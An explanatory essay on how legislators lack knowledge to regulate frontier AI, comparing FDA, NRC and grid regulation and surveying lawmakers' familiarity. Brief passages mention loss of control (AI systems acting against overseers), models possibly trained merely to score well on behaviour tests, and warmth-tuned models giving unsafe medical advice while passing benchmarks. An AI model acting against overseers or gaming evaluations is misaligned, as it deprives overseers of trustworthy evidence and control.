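# The knowledge gap in AI regulation, and how drug and energy regulators handle technical complexity

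## What does it mean to lack the knowledge to regulate AI?

AI regulation is the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, sell and run artificial intelligence systems. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to train. Those companies hold most of the expertise and evidence, and many legislators say openly that they do not understand the technology well enough to write rules for it. Governments have faced this problem before. Companies need government permission to sell a cancer drug or run a nuclear reactor, even though hardly anyone in a legislature could judge the drug or the reactor's cooling system.

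"Lack of knowledge" can mean at least three things. A policymaker may not know what is already public about a technology (lack of familiarity). A company may know something about its product that the government does not (private information). Or nobody, including the company, may know the answer yet (shared uncertainty). Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

### Statutes, rules and agencies

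Legislatures rarely write technical rules themselves. They pass a statute that sets goals and gives powers to an agency, whose staff work out the details. Lawyers call this delegation. The agency writes rules that bind a whole industry and decides individual cases, such as whether a plant gets a licence or a company pays a fine. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it issues the final version.

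Courts review an agency's rules and its decisions. A judge checks whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, but does not redo the engineering. In 1978, in a dispute that arose from the licensing of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not add procedural steps that the agency has not chosen.

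Three American examples come up often in the AI debate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety, efficacy and security of drugs, biological products and medical devices, and for the safety of the food supply, according to the FDA's *What We Do*. A company must get the agency's approval before it can sell a new drug, and the approval is based on evidence that the company supplies.

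Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 as an independent agency led by five commissioners. It replaced an agency that was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power (NRC, 2012). The NRC regulates commercial reactors through licensing, inspection and enforcement, and reports an annual budget of about $1 billion.

Two bodies oversee the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is an independent federal agency, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit organisation that drafts technical standards with the industry. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, FERC approves NERC's standards or orders changes to them, and approved standards bind the owners, operators and users of the transmission system.

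The grid also shows how far removed legislators can be from the technical details of regulation. After the blackout of 14 August 2003, the largest in North American history, Congress passed a statute in 2005 that called for an organisation to develop and enforce mandatory reliability standards. By August 2023, more than 80 standards were in effect, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*. One of them, worked out by people who run power lines, requires the owners of transmission lines to keep trees away from the wires, because trees had historically been a major cause of cascading blackouts.

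Calls for an "FDA for AI" go back to 2017, and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, has collected several of them. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, likened complex drugs to black-box algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to follow. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who favour licences for frontier models, pointed out that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require similar permissions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think such proposals would lead to technological stagnation. AI Now worries about certificates that amount to box-ticking and about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

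The comparison is attractive because each of these agencies judges products that its industry understands better than legislators do. Legislators did not have to study pharmacology themselves, because Congress paid for staff who had and put the burden of proof on the companies that wanted to sell their products. For the grid, Congress went further and let an organisation full of industry engineers draft the standards.

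### Before sale and after harm

A government can step in before a company sells a product or after the product has hurt someone. A company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval or run a reactor without a licence from the NRC. The main alternative is liability, under which a company can sell without prior approval, but victims can sue for damages if the product harms them. Many industries are subject to both.

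In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that should decide the choice between liability and regulation: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether that party could pay in full for the harm, whether it would actually be sued, and how much each system costs to administer.

When a company knows more about its risks than the regulator does, that favours liability over regulation. A regulator who misjudges the risk will demand too much care or too little, while a company that expects to pay for its accidents can use what it knows to choose its own precautions. But a company will take too little care if it expects to avoid being sued, or to run out of money before it has paid. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that either system can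 be the better choice and that using both is generally better than relying on one.

In AI these considerations conflict. The companies know more, which favours liability. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes harms that are hard to trace to any particular design choice. Responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the firms that build and deploy applications on it, and the user. Victims who cannot tell whom to sue may never sue, and a company cannot fully compensate for a disaster that costs more than its assets.

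The argument from knowledge also depends on somebody having the knowledge, and this matters more for AI than for most products. If the developer knows as little as the government, making the developer liable may still encourage caution, but it does not give the decision to anyone better informed.

### Lack of familiarity

In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the congressional staff who come to him for help. Their only direction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI". Much of what they need to know is already in print, including what a language model is, roughly how companies train one, which tests exist and what their known faults are. A legislator who has never heard of a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a reactor loses the water that carries heat away from its fuel, has the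 same kind of gap, and an introductory textbook on reactors would fill it.

Teaching helps, and so does hiring experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, argues that the US Congress particularly needs expert staff because it has to write laws itself, while civil servants in parliamentary systems do more of the policy development. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to provide this expertise in 1972 and abolished it in the 1990s. Germany kept its equivalent and, as Transformer reports, had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

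Such staff need to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, or they will rely on briefings sponsored by AI companies for the answers. They do not need to be leading experts in the field.

### Private information

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an independent evaluator, look at internal data and documents to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the evaluator's main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

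Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that he recognised the case against publication, but that it did not rule out showing the report to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

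Byrne could not have read the information he wanted, because it was not public. Like Anthropic, drug companies hold private information about their own products, since they sponsor the trials and hold the results. The obvious remedy is to require companies to disclose such information, either to the public or only to the government. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information for companies to disclose about the models they use in-house, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list is intended both for public documents and for the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require, and the paper weighs the risks and benefits of each disclosure.

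A duty to disclose does little when the regulator ignores the warnings it receives, as the accident at Three Mile Island shows. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The incident foreshadowed parts of an accident eighteen months later that damaged the core of another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found a serious lack of communication about safety within and among the companies that built and ran the plant, which is an example of private information. But it found a similar problem inside the NRC. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

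A company may also avoid finding out about the risks of its AI. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to argue that AI firms may have reasons to conceal evidence of risk, distort it, or prevent it from being produced. To counter the last of these, a government needs to require companies to run the tests as well as hand over the results.

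### Shared uncertainty

Even an unredacted report would not have settled everything for Byrne's committee. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

Uncertainty is greatest about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems act against the people meant to oversee them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to do so. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

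Tests can also miss more ordinary failings. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. But they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so a regulator who saw only the benchmark results would not have noticed the problem.

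New drugs begin in the same condition, because the manufacturer does not know before the trials whether a compound works. Reactors can enter it suddenly. Nobody hid the damage to the core at Three Mile Island, but the President's Commission found significant delays before anyone fully recognised it, even after supervisors had taken charge.

Only research can reduce this kind of ignorance, and research takes time that a legislature may not have. Bengio and colleagues call the result an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave the public unprotected. Governments facing shared uncertainty therefore have to decide what to permit while the research continues. Expertise alone is not enough to make that decision, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

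### When the remedy does not fit

A month of machine learning classes would not solve the problem Byrne's committee had on 4 December, because Anthropic would still have the missing pages. A disclosure law could give a regulator test results, but a regulator without technical staff would have to ask the companies what the results meant. Cotra thinks much of the talk about outside bodies "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies do not yet make the sort of structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

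The gaps also make each other worse. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Outside scientists therefore cannot repeat the work or examine the newest models, so questions they might help answer stay open longer. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, commented on a draft report on AI policy in California. It treated how little the public can see into AI companies and how poorly scientists understand the companies' systems as separate problems, and expected evidence on both to arrive too slowly unless policymakers acted to bring it out (CDT, 2025).

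Anthropic's objection still has some force. If the speed of AI development is itself a danger, publishing methods that would help competitors go faster could add to it. That is a reason to share the evidence through a confidential channel like the one Byrne requested rather than publish it in full, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the government altogether.

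## How much do legislators know about AI, and why not more?

Most of the evidence on what legislators know about AI is self-reported. Reporters and researchers have asked them whether they use it, how much they have heard about it and how well they feel they understand it. The answers vary widely. One senator rated her knowledge at 1.5 out of 10, while a congressman in his seventies went back to university to study machine learning. These answers concern unfamiliarity, the kind of ignorance that reading and good advice can fix. The way legislatures pay for advice explains much of it.

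### Surveys in the United States

In September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told the news site Axios that they had never used AI or rarely did (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, 2026). "Heavens no," said Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. James Risch, the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it either. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the law on technology, said he didn't think he had ever used it. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that writes spending bills, said she needed a "primer on AI".

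Several colleagues of about the same age use AI constantly. John Hickenlooper, a 74-year-old senator, said he used it for everything and could not believe any senator didn't. Bobby Scott, who is 79, uses it every day. Don Beyer, the congressman who went back to university, is 76. The two dozen happened to talk to reporters, so their number is weak evidence of what share of Congress avoids AI.

Ohio's legislators look quite different. On 2 March 2026, pollsters asked the 132 members of the state's General Assembly six questions about AI in a recurring anonymous survey, and 40 answered. Most of them used AI in their work as legislators and thought it made them more efficient, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. They were less sure about policy, with 38% undecided on whether government should use more AI and 39% on whether students should use it for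 schoolwork. The parties also disagreed about who should regulate AI, but very few people answered from each party. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% of Democrats who wanted federal regulation would be eleven people, and the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation would be two.

AI use is growing in Washington too. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the Penta Group, a consultancy. In the survey, 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. But the sample included the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the figure does not describe legislators alone.

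The best-sampled evidence is on local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) uses two random-sample surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The non-profit CivicPulse collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials felt inadequately informed about AI. Few of them will write rules for frontier models, but they may well have to decide whether their local government should buy an AI product.

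An earlier survey of state legislators drew far fewer replies. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. In one question, respondents rated how much they had heard about AI before that day, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", which measures exposure rather than knowledge.

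Respondents to the same survey also had to choose between the view that it was too soon to regulate AI because "we don't know enough about it yet" and the view that the risks of waiting were too large. Sixty-five percent chose to start regulating, with no significant difference between the parties. So even a year before ChatGPT, most respondents did not think ignorance was a reason to wait, though legislators who cared about AI may have been more likely to reply.

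In the spring of 2023, several members of Congress rated their understanding of AI from one to ten for Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself a 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace said eight or nine. Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, said five, as did Representative Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books on AI.

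### Britain, the European Parliament and Zambia

British MPs were hardly more confident than the Americans. YouGov surveyed 108 of them in May 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, although 44% were optimistic about it, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). The government had just given existing regulators the job of overseeing AI, but 69% of the MPs lacked confidence in those regulators, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*. Conservative and Labour members gave almost the same answers about the regulators' skills.

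In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) examined transcripts of two public hearings of the European Parliament's special committee on AI, one on AI and bias and the other on data strategy. The committee had 34 full members and held 30 hearings between September 2020 and March 2022. Chiappetta concluded that members' understanding of AI was limited and that some regarded it as sentient and able to regulate itself. However, members did recognise that AI systems can be biased and can discriminate, and they wanted rules to deal with this.

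This method measures understanding more directly than a self-rating does, because it is based on how politicians talk about the technology when experts are in the room. But the results depend heavily on how the reader interprets their words. Politicians often speak loosely, and a member who says that an algorithm "decides" something may have no view on whether machines have minds. Two hearings out of thirty are also little evidence for judging a parliament.

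Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff to find out what training they needed. The survey found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of how to govern AI, according to the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments.

### Use, confidence and understanding

The Fox News ratings show why self-assessments are hard to interpret. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, rated himself three or four points below Mace, perhaps because he had a better idea of how much there was to know. A low rating can come from ignorance or from knowing how difficult the field is, and a high one from expertise or from never having faced a hard question. Self-assessments also tend to be reported as fact when they are repeated. Appraise reported that 23% of MPs felt they understood AI's implications, while Information Age wrote that 23% did understand them.

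Local officials who feel inadequately informed about AI share that feeling with many of the people who elected them. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 45% of American adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 53% said just some or hardly anything. The public felt no better informed than in April 2025, when the figures were 47% and 51%.

Testing knowledge directly is not hard. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the general public, included three multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. It classed anyone who got all three right as having high knowledge. None of the surveys of American legislators or British MPs described here included such questions. But three questions like these would not show whether someone knows enough to draft a law on frontier models, which requires understanding,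 for example, what a company's safety test measures and what a good score leaves uncertain.

Personal use is an even weaker measure of knowledge. A person can use a chatbot every day without learning how the company trained it, what it could do without its safeguards or what the company is running in-house. Mark Sewards, a British MP, launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions. He had to adjust it and add safeguards after journalists prompted it into some unusual replies, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

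Some legislators who don't use AI defend that choice. Senator Tim Kaine told Axios that he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more. Pallone said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that it needs regulation. That comparison supports a decision to regulate, but it is less helpful for deciding what the rules should require. How much of that legislators must understand themselves is a separate question.

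Still, never using AI is a disadvantage for a legislator. Kaine's only real experience with it was a tool that summarised his email chains, often incorrectly. Someone who judges the technology by that tool will badly underestimate the best models, and may dismiss a warning about them that a regular user would take seriously. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, made the modest claim that experience "helps", which seems about right. Legislators who use AI get a sense of what it can do, but they learn very little about what a company knows or whether its tests are any good.

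### The Office of Technology Assessment

Until 1995 Congress had its own staff to study technical questions, at the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office by statute in 1972, and it was at work by 1974. Committee chairs requested studies, which a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve. The requesting committee got the full report, and every member of Congress could get a summary. Reports generally set out policy options without recommending one. Some requests needed only a quick scientific opinion, while a full study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

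The office produced about 750 reports, according to Transformer, or more than 30 for each year it existed. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for bringing the office back, mentions acid rain and the accuracy of lie detectors among the subjects it covered. In Moran's view, the office gave members of Congress good information about a new technology from a source other than the industry selling it.

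The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and his fellow Republicans abolished it as part of a drive for smaller government. Opponents had also complained that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The complaint about speed would be stronger for AI than it was for acid rain, because a two-year study would describe models that were no longer in use by the time it came out.

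According to *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* (Kornberg and Whitehead, 2026), Gingrich cut the funding of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the staff of the Congressional Research Service at the same time. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, and the Research Service answers members' questions on almost any subject.

The closest thing to a successor is the GAO's science and technology assessment team, which the agency set up in 2019 and has expanded from 49 people to more than 100. The team writes in-depth assessments of important technologies and helps Congress oversee federal science programmes. Kevin Kosar, the American Enterprise Institute scholar who wants Congress to hire more experts of its own, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The old office answered to a board of legislators from both parties, whereas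 the new team is part of an audit agency with many other duties.

In 2023 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, proposed that the team also run a hub to connect members and their staff with outside scientists. Kornberg and Whitehead, writing for the same institute, were still asking for such a hub in June 2026.

Kosar thinks Congress has delayed reviving the office because voters tend to assume it has too many staff already, so few members want to be seen hiring more. Money is a poor explanation. Zach Graves, who joined Kosar in arguing for a revived office in 2018, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year, which is still a tiny part of federal spending. Congress sets the budgets of its own support agencies, so it could fund one whenever it liked.

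In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. This was one of the larger partisan gaps in the survey, though the two parties agreed on a good deal else. A legislator who distrusts regulation can reasonably see a bigger technical staff as the first step towards more regulation.

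### Staff, pay and time

A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff. That limit dates from 1975, and the population has since grown by more than 100 million. According to Kornberg and Whitehead, an office has about $1.5 million a year to spend, which does not cover competitive salaries for all 18. Splitting the entire budget among them would give each about $83,000. AI companies offer salaries and stock that Congress cannot match.

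Those staff also have other work. The average House member represents more than 750,000 people, many of whom want help with a pension or a visa, and the same small office handles every subject Congress votes on. Staff have to fit a bill on frontier models around all of that. The Great American AI Act, a draft framework that two House members released in June 2026, is nearly 270 pages long. Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills this year, by Transformer's count.

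Legislatures normally keep their specialists on committee staffs, but House committees lost 35% of their staff between 1997 and 2015, and Senate committees lost 15%. In written testimony to the House in March, Rackey (2026) said that committee funding had since stagnated well below even recent levels, which makes it harder to hire experts. Neither chamber has a central committee for technology, because Congress last reorganised its committees in the 1970s. Many committees therefore hold hearings on AI, and no single staff builds up knowledge of it.

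Congressional staff have long complained that Congress lacks expertise, time and resources. In a 2016 survey of senior staff, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24% were "very satisfied" with their access, the Brennan Center reports. Only 6% in the same survey were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand policy and deliberate on it, according to the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*.

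Access to expertise may have improved since. In *State of the Congress 2024*, Goldschmidt (2024) found that the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. She thinks this was probably due to the work of a House committee on modernising Congress. The result should be treated with some caution, because only 138 of more than 2,700 people replied to the later survey and the question was about policy in general rather than AI. Better access also doesn't give staff time to use the expertise, and 81% of the same respondents felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs.

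The Brennan Center gives two examples of what can go wrong when Congress lacks good technical advice. In 2009 Congress passed a law to digitise medical records, backed by some $30 billion of federal money, but did not address how hospitals would send records to each other. In 2016 senators from both parties drafted a bill that would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption, which keeps everyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message. Privacy technology specialists heavily criticised the bill. Poor advice may not be the only reason for either episode, but a competent engineer could have quickly pointed out the problem in both cases.

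Congress may also need to know more than it used to. For decades the courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress could write vague laws and let the agency fill the gaps. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Kornberg and Whitehead think Congress should respond by writing more specific laws, which would be hard for the staff described above.

### Lobbyists and fellows

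When a legislature does not pay for advice, other people supply it. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to disclosures that Transformer collected. The $48.5 million total is slightly more than a year of the Office of Technology Assessment would have cost in today's money, though the comparison is rough because much of Google's and Meta's spending was on matters other than AI. Moran adds that six of the largest technology companies between them employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 in all.

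Lobbyists often know their subject well, and what they say may be accurate, but a member's office with nobody who knows the subject cannot tell what they have left out. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom congressional staff consult about AI, gives the example of Nvidia. The company has plenty of experts on chips, but it also makes money from selling chips, and Congress has to decide which ones it may sell and to whom. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told".

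Some legislators don't see company advice as a problem. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI, and Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Academics did well with both parties when the question was about a particular issue, such as the ethics of AI or its effect on national security. This suggests that members of both parties would listen to a neutral source of advice if one were rebuilt.

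Fellowships are the main alternative to lobbyists. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends experts in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's foundation trains mid-career conservative staff and helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, sessions with experts, and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

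Critics say that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow with a background in AI may bring the field's assumptions or hope to work for one of its companies afterwards. But almost anyone who understands frontier models well has worked with or near the companies that build them, so a rule against all such links would exclude most of the qualified people. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also wonders why Congress borrows expertise from the private sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

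AI itself is now another source of advice. If more than a quarter of federal policymakers already form their views partly with its help, some are presumably asking a company's product about rules for that company. This can matter even if nobody intends any bias, because a model can give a confident, readable answer to a question that researchers have not settled, and a hurried staff member may not check it.

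### The German and British offices

Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it for the Bundestag, whose members decide what it studies. Parliament can therefore draw on researchers without employing them all. They were already in place when ChatGPT appeared, which helps explain how the Bundestag could have a study of generative AI within six months.

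Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989 and does most of its work on a smaller scale. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, written for members of both Houses, and its board includes MPs, peers and outside scientists. A busy MP might read a briefing that short, but it can only explain what a language model is, not examine a company's safety claims in detail.

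The closure of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 may not fully explain why American legislators know so little about AI. Britain kept its equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, yet after more than thirty years of its briefings only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for society. The survey took place six months after ChatGPT's launch, when almost everyone was still catching up, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without the office. Still, the result suggests that besides a good supply of neutral information, members need time to absorb it and staff to remind them that it exists.

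Britain has also put much of its new expertise in the executive rather than parliament. Government fellowships bring people from industry into the civil service for a year, and the AI Security Institute may pay more than civil service limits allow. This helps ministers, but it leaves MPs partly dependent on the government for the knowledge they need to question it. Canada gets outside advice from a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly report to policymakers.

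### What good advisers could not tell them

Even a revived Office of Technology Assessment would have had access only to the redacted version of METR's report on Anthropic. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, but they have to know what to ask for. Readers of METR's report could at least see that something was missing. If a company has let no outside evaluator in, a committee might not know that relevant evidence exists.

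There are also questions that even the company cannot answer. EPTA is the network of European parliamentary technology offices, whose job is to give parliaments clear answers. In a report on AI and democracy, it told policymakers that researchers "struggle to predict the current and future capabilities" of generative AI because the technology is opaque, complex and developing quickly.

Part of the difficulty is that test results depend on how the testers set up the model, including which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can use on each. A model that fails under one setup may succeed under another, so a failure can mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or only that the testers did not find a way to elicit it. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and accurately report different results.

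An adviser can explain this to a legislator in half an hour, but cannot supply the missing science. The explanation is still worthwhile, because a legislator who understands it will not take a single score as proof of safety.

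## Must legislators understand a technology to regulate it?

Members of Congress disagree about whether they need to use AI to regulate it. An anonymous House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that "anyone who's overseeing this has to be someone who's a regular user" of AI. John Hickenlooper and Jim Banks also see value in using it, while Frank Pallone and Tim Kaine, who hardly use it, think they can write rules without it.

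Pallone's comparison of AI with heroin works well for bans, since a legislator can ban heroin and rely on a chemist to identify it. A law that permits AI under conditions is harder to write, because somebody has to choose the conditions and decide which systems they cover.

No test can identify AI the way a chemist's test identifies a substance. In The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that even technical experts struggle to agree on a definition, because the technology keeps changing. Predictive text, television recommendations and the face recognition that unlocks a phone all count as AI. A law that covered all of it would burden trivial products. Legislators could instead list the methods in use today, but the law might then fail to cover methods introduced next year.

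Legislators can just as easily get thresholds wrong. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Legislators need someone to suggest such a number, and the people best placed to do so often work for the companies it would affect. But the Act lets the European Commission change the number later, so legislators did not have to choose one that would always be right.

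### Why legislatures delegate

The best-known theory of when legislatures leave the details to others comes from *Delegating Powers* (1999), by the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran. Their article from the same year, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Legislators can work out a policy's details in committee, which takes time and expertise, or hand them to an agency, which may not do what they want. The theory assumes that legislators mainly want to win re-election. They delegate until the control they would lose by handing over one more decision matters as much to them as the work they would save.

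Congress gives up some control when it delegates a decision to an agency. The agency can depart from what Congress intended, and overturning its rule normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a new law. Congress can prevent this by writing the specific requirement into the statute. If the workplace safety law of 1970 had limited benzene in the air to one part per million, the Labor Department would have had to apply that limit, and the courts would have enforced it. But Congress would then have had to pass another law to change the limit if research showed it was wrong.

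Epstein and O'Halloran compare airline safety with tax to show why Congress delegates some complex subjects and not others. Congress delegates airline safety because it requires engineering expertise, almost everyone wants fewer crashes, and legislators get little credit for safe flights but plenty of blame after an accident. Tax is complicated too, but Congress keeps writing tax law in minute detail because legislators can win an industry's support by granting it a special tax break.

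Uncertainty makes legislators more likely to delegate to agencies. An agency can hire specialists, run tests and gather data on a scale that 535 members of Congress and their staff cannot. Agencies also have more reason to develop expertise, because their rules take effect without another vote, whereas the full House or Senate may change a proposal that a committee has studied for months.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory on 257 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They scored each law's discretion as d = r − c, where r is the share of the law's main provisions that delegate decisions to the executive, and c is r multiplied by the share of fourteen possible constraints that the law contains. If half of a law's main provisions delegate decisions and the law contains seven of the fourteen constraints, then r is 0.5, c is 0.25 and d is 0.25.

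The average discretion score was only 0.18. Twenty-five of the laws, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage, delegated nothing, and only nine scored above 0.5. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers, and higher for more complex subjects.

Complexity is hard to measure, though. The main proxy was the number of hearings that the responsible committee held, but a committee may hold many hearings because a subject is popular. A second measure, the breadth of the committee's responsibilities, gave a similar result, but it is closely related to the first.

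Critics such as the law professor David Schoenbrod think that Congress delegates to avoid blame for hard choices. Epstein and O'Halloran answer that Congress writes tax and minimum wage laws itself, even though these are among the most contentious issues in politics. This is a good answer for the laws they studied but is less reassuring for AI. Delegation is safest when legislators and the agency want the same thing, as they do in preventing air crashes. Legislators disagree about which AI risks matter most, so an agency with a vague mandate would make that choice for them.

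The theory gives a fairly clear idea of what legislators have to understand. Epstein and O'Halloran picture policy as a pyramid. For Social Security, the decision about who receives benefits is at the top, and the decision about which day the cheques go out is near the bottom. Congress has to make the decisions at the top, and the courts require it to give agencies at least an "intelligible principle" to follow.

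For AI, legislators' decisions include which harms to prevent, whether a company needs permission before it sells a model, which side bears the burden of proof and how much risk to accept. They can make these decisions without knowing how to train a model, just as people who could not have run a clinical trial wrote the drug laws. But they do need a rough idea of what evidence is obtainable. For example, no company can currently prove that a model would never deceive its users, so none could comply with a law that required such proof.

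### How non-experts supervise experts

After Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to supervise people who know more than it does. It writes many of the tools for this into the original statute. Of the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran examined, 55% contained reporting requirements, half put an expiry date on some delegated power, 29% made the agency consult someone before acting, 26% gave people a way to appeal, and 12% explicitly required public hearings.

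None of these tools requires a legislator to redo the agency's analysis. A yearly report lets a member compare accidents from year to year and ask about the difference. An expiry date on the agency's powers forces it to justify them again. When the president nominates someone to run the agency, senators can judge the nominee's record and financial interests without following the science. At a hearing, they can ask why the agency approved a product that its own staff had doubts about.

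Congress also relies on complaints. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which affected groups bring problems to them. Fire alarms take legislators much less effort, because the groups already know the subject and are keen to explain what the agency has done wrong.

Relying on complaints to alert Congress to bad rules would probably work badly for AI at the moment. A company that finds a rule too strict will complain promptly and in detail. People harmed by a lax rule may not know that a model was involved, and outsiders cannot see the systems that companies use only in-house. Congress would therefore hear much more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too lax.

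It is hard to tell how well this supervision works, even for older agencies. Congress rarely cuts an agency's budget as punishment or rejects a nominee. This could mean that Congress has little influence, or equally that the threat alone keeps agencies in line. Epstein and O'Halloran accept that control over better-informed experts will always be imperfect.

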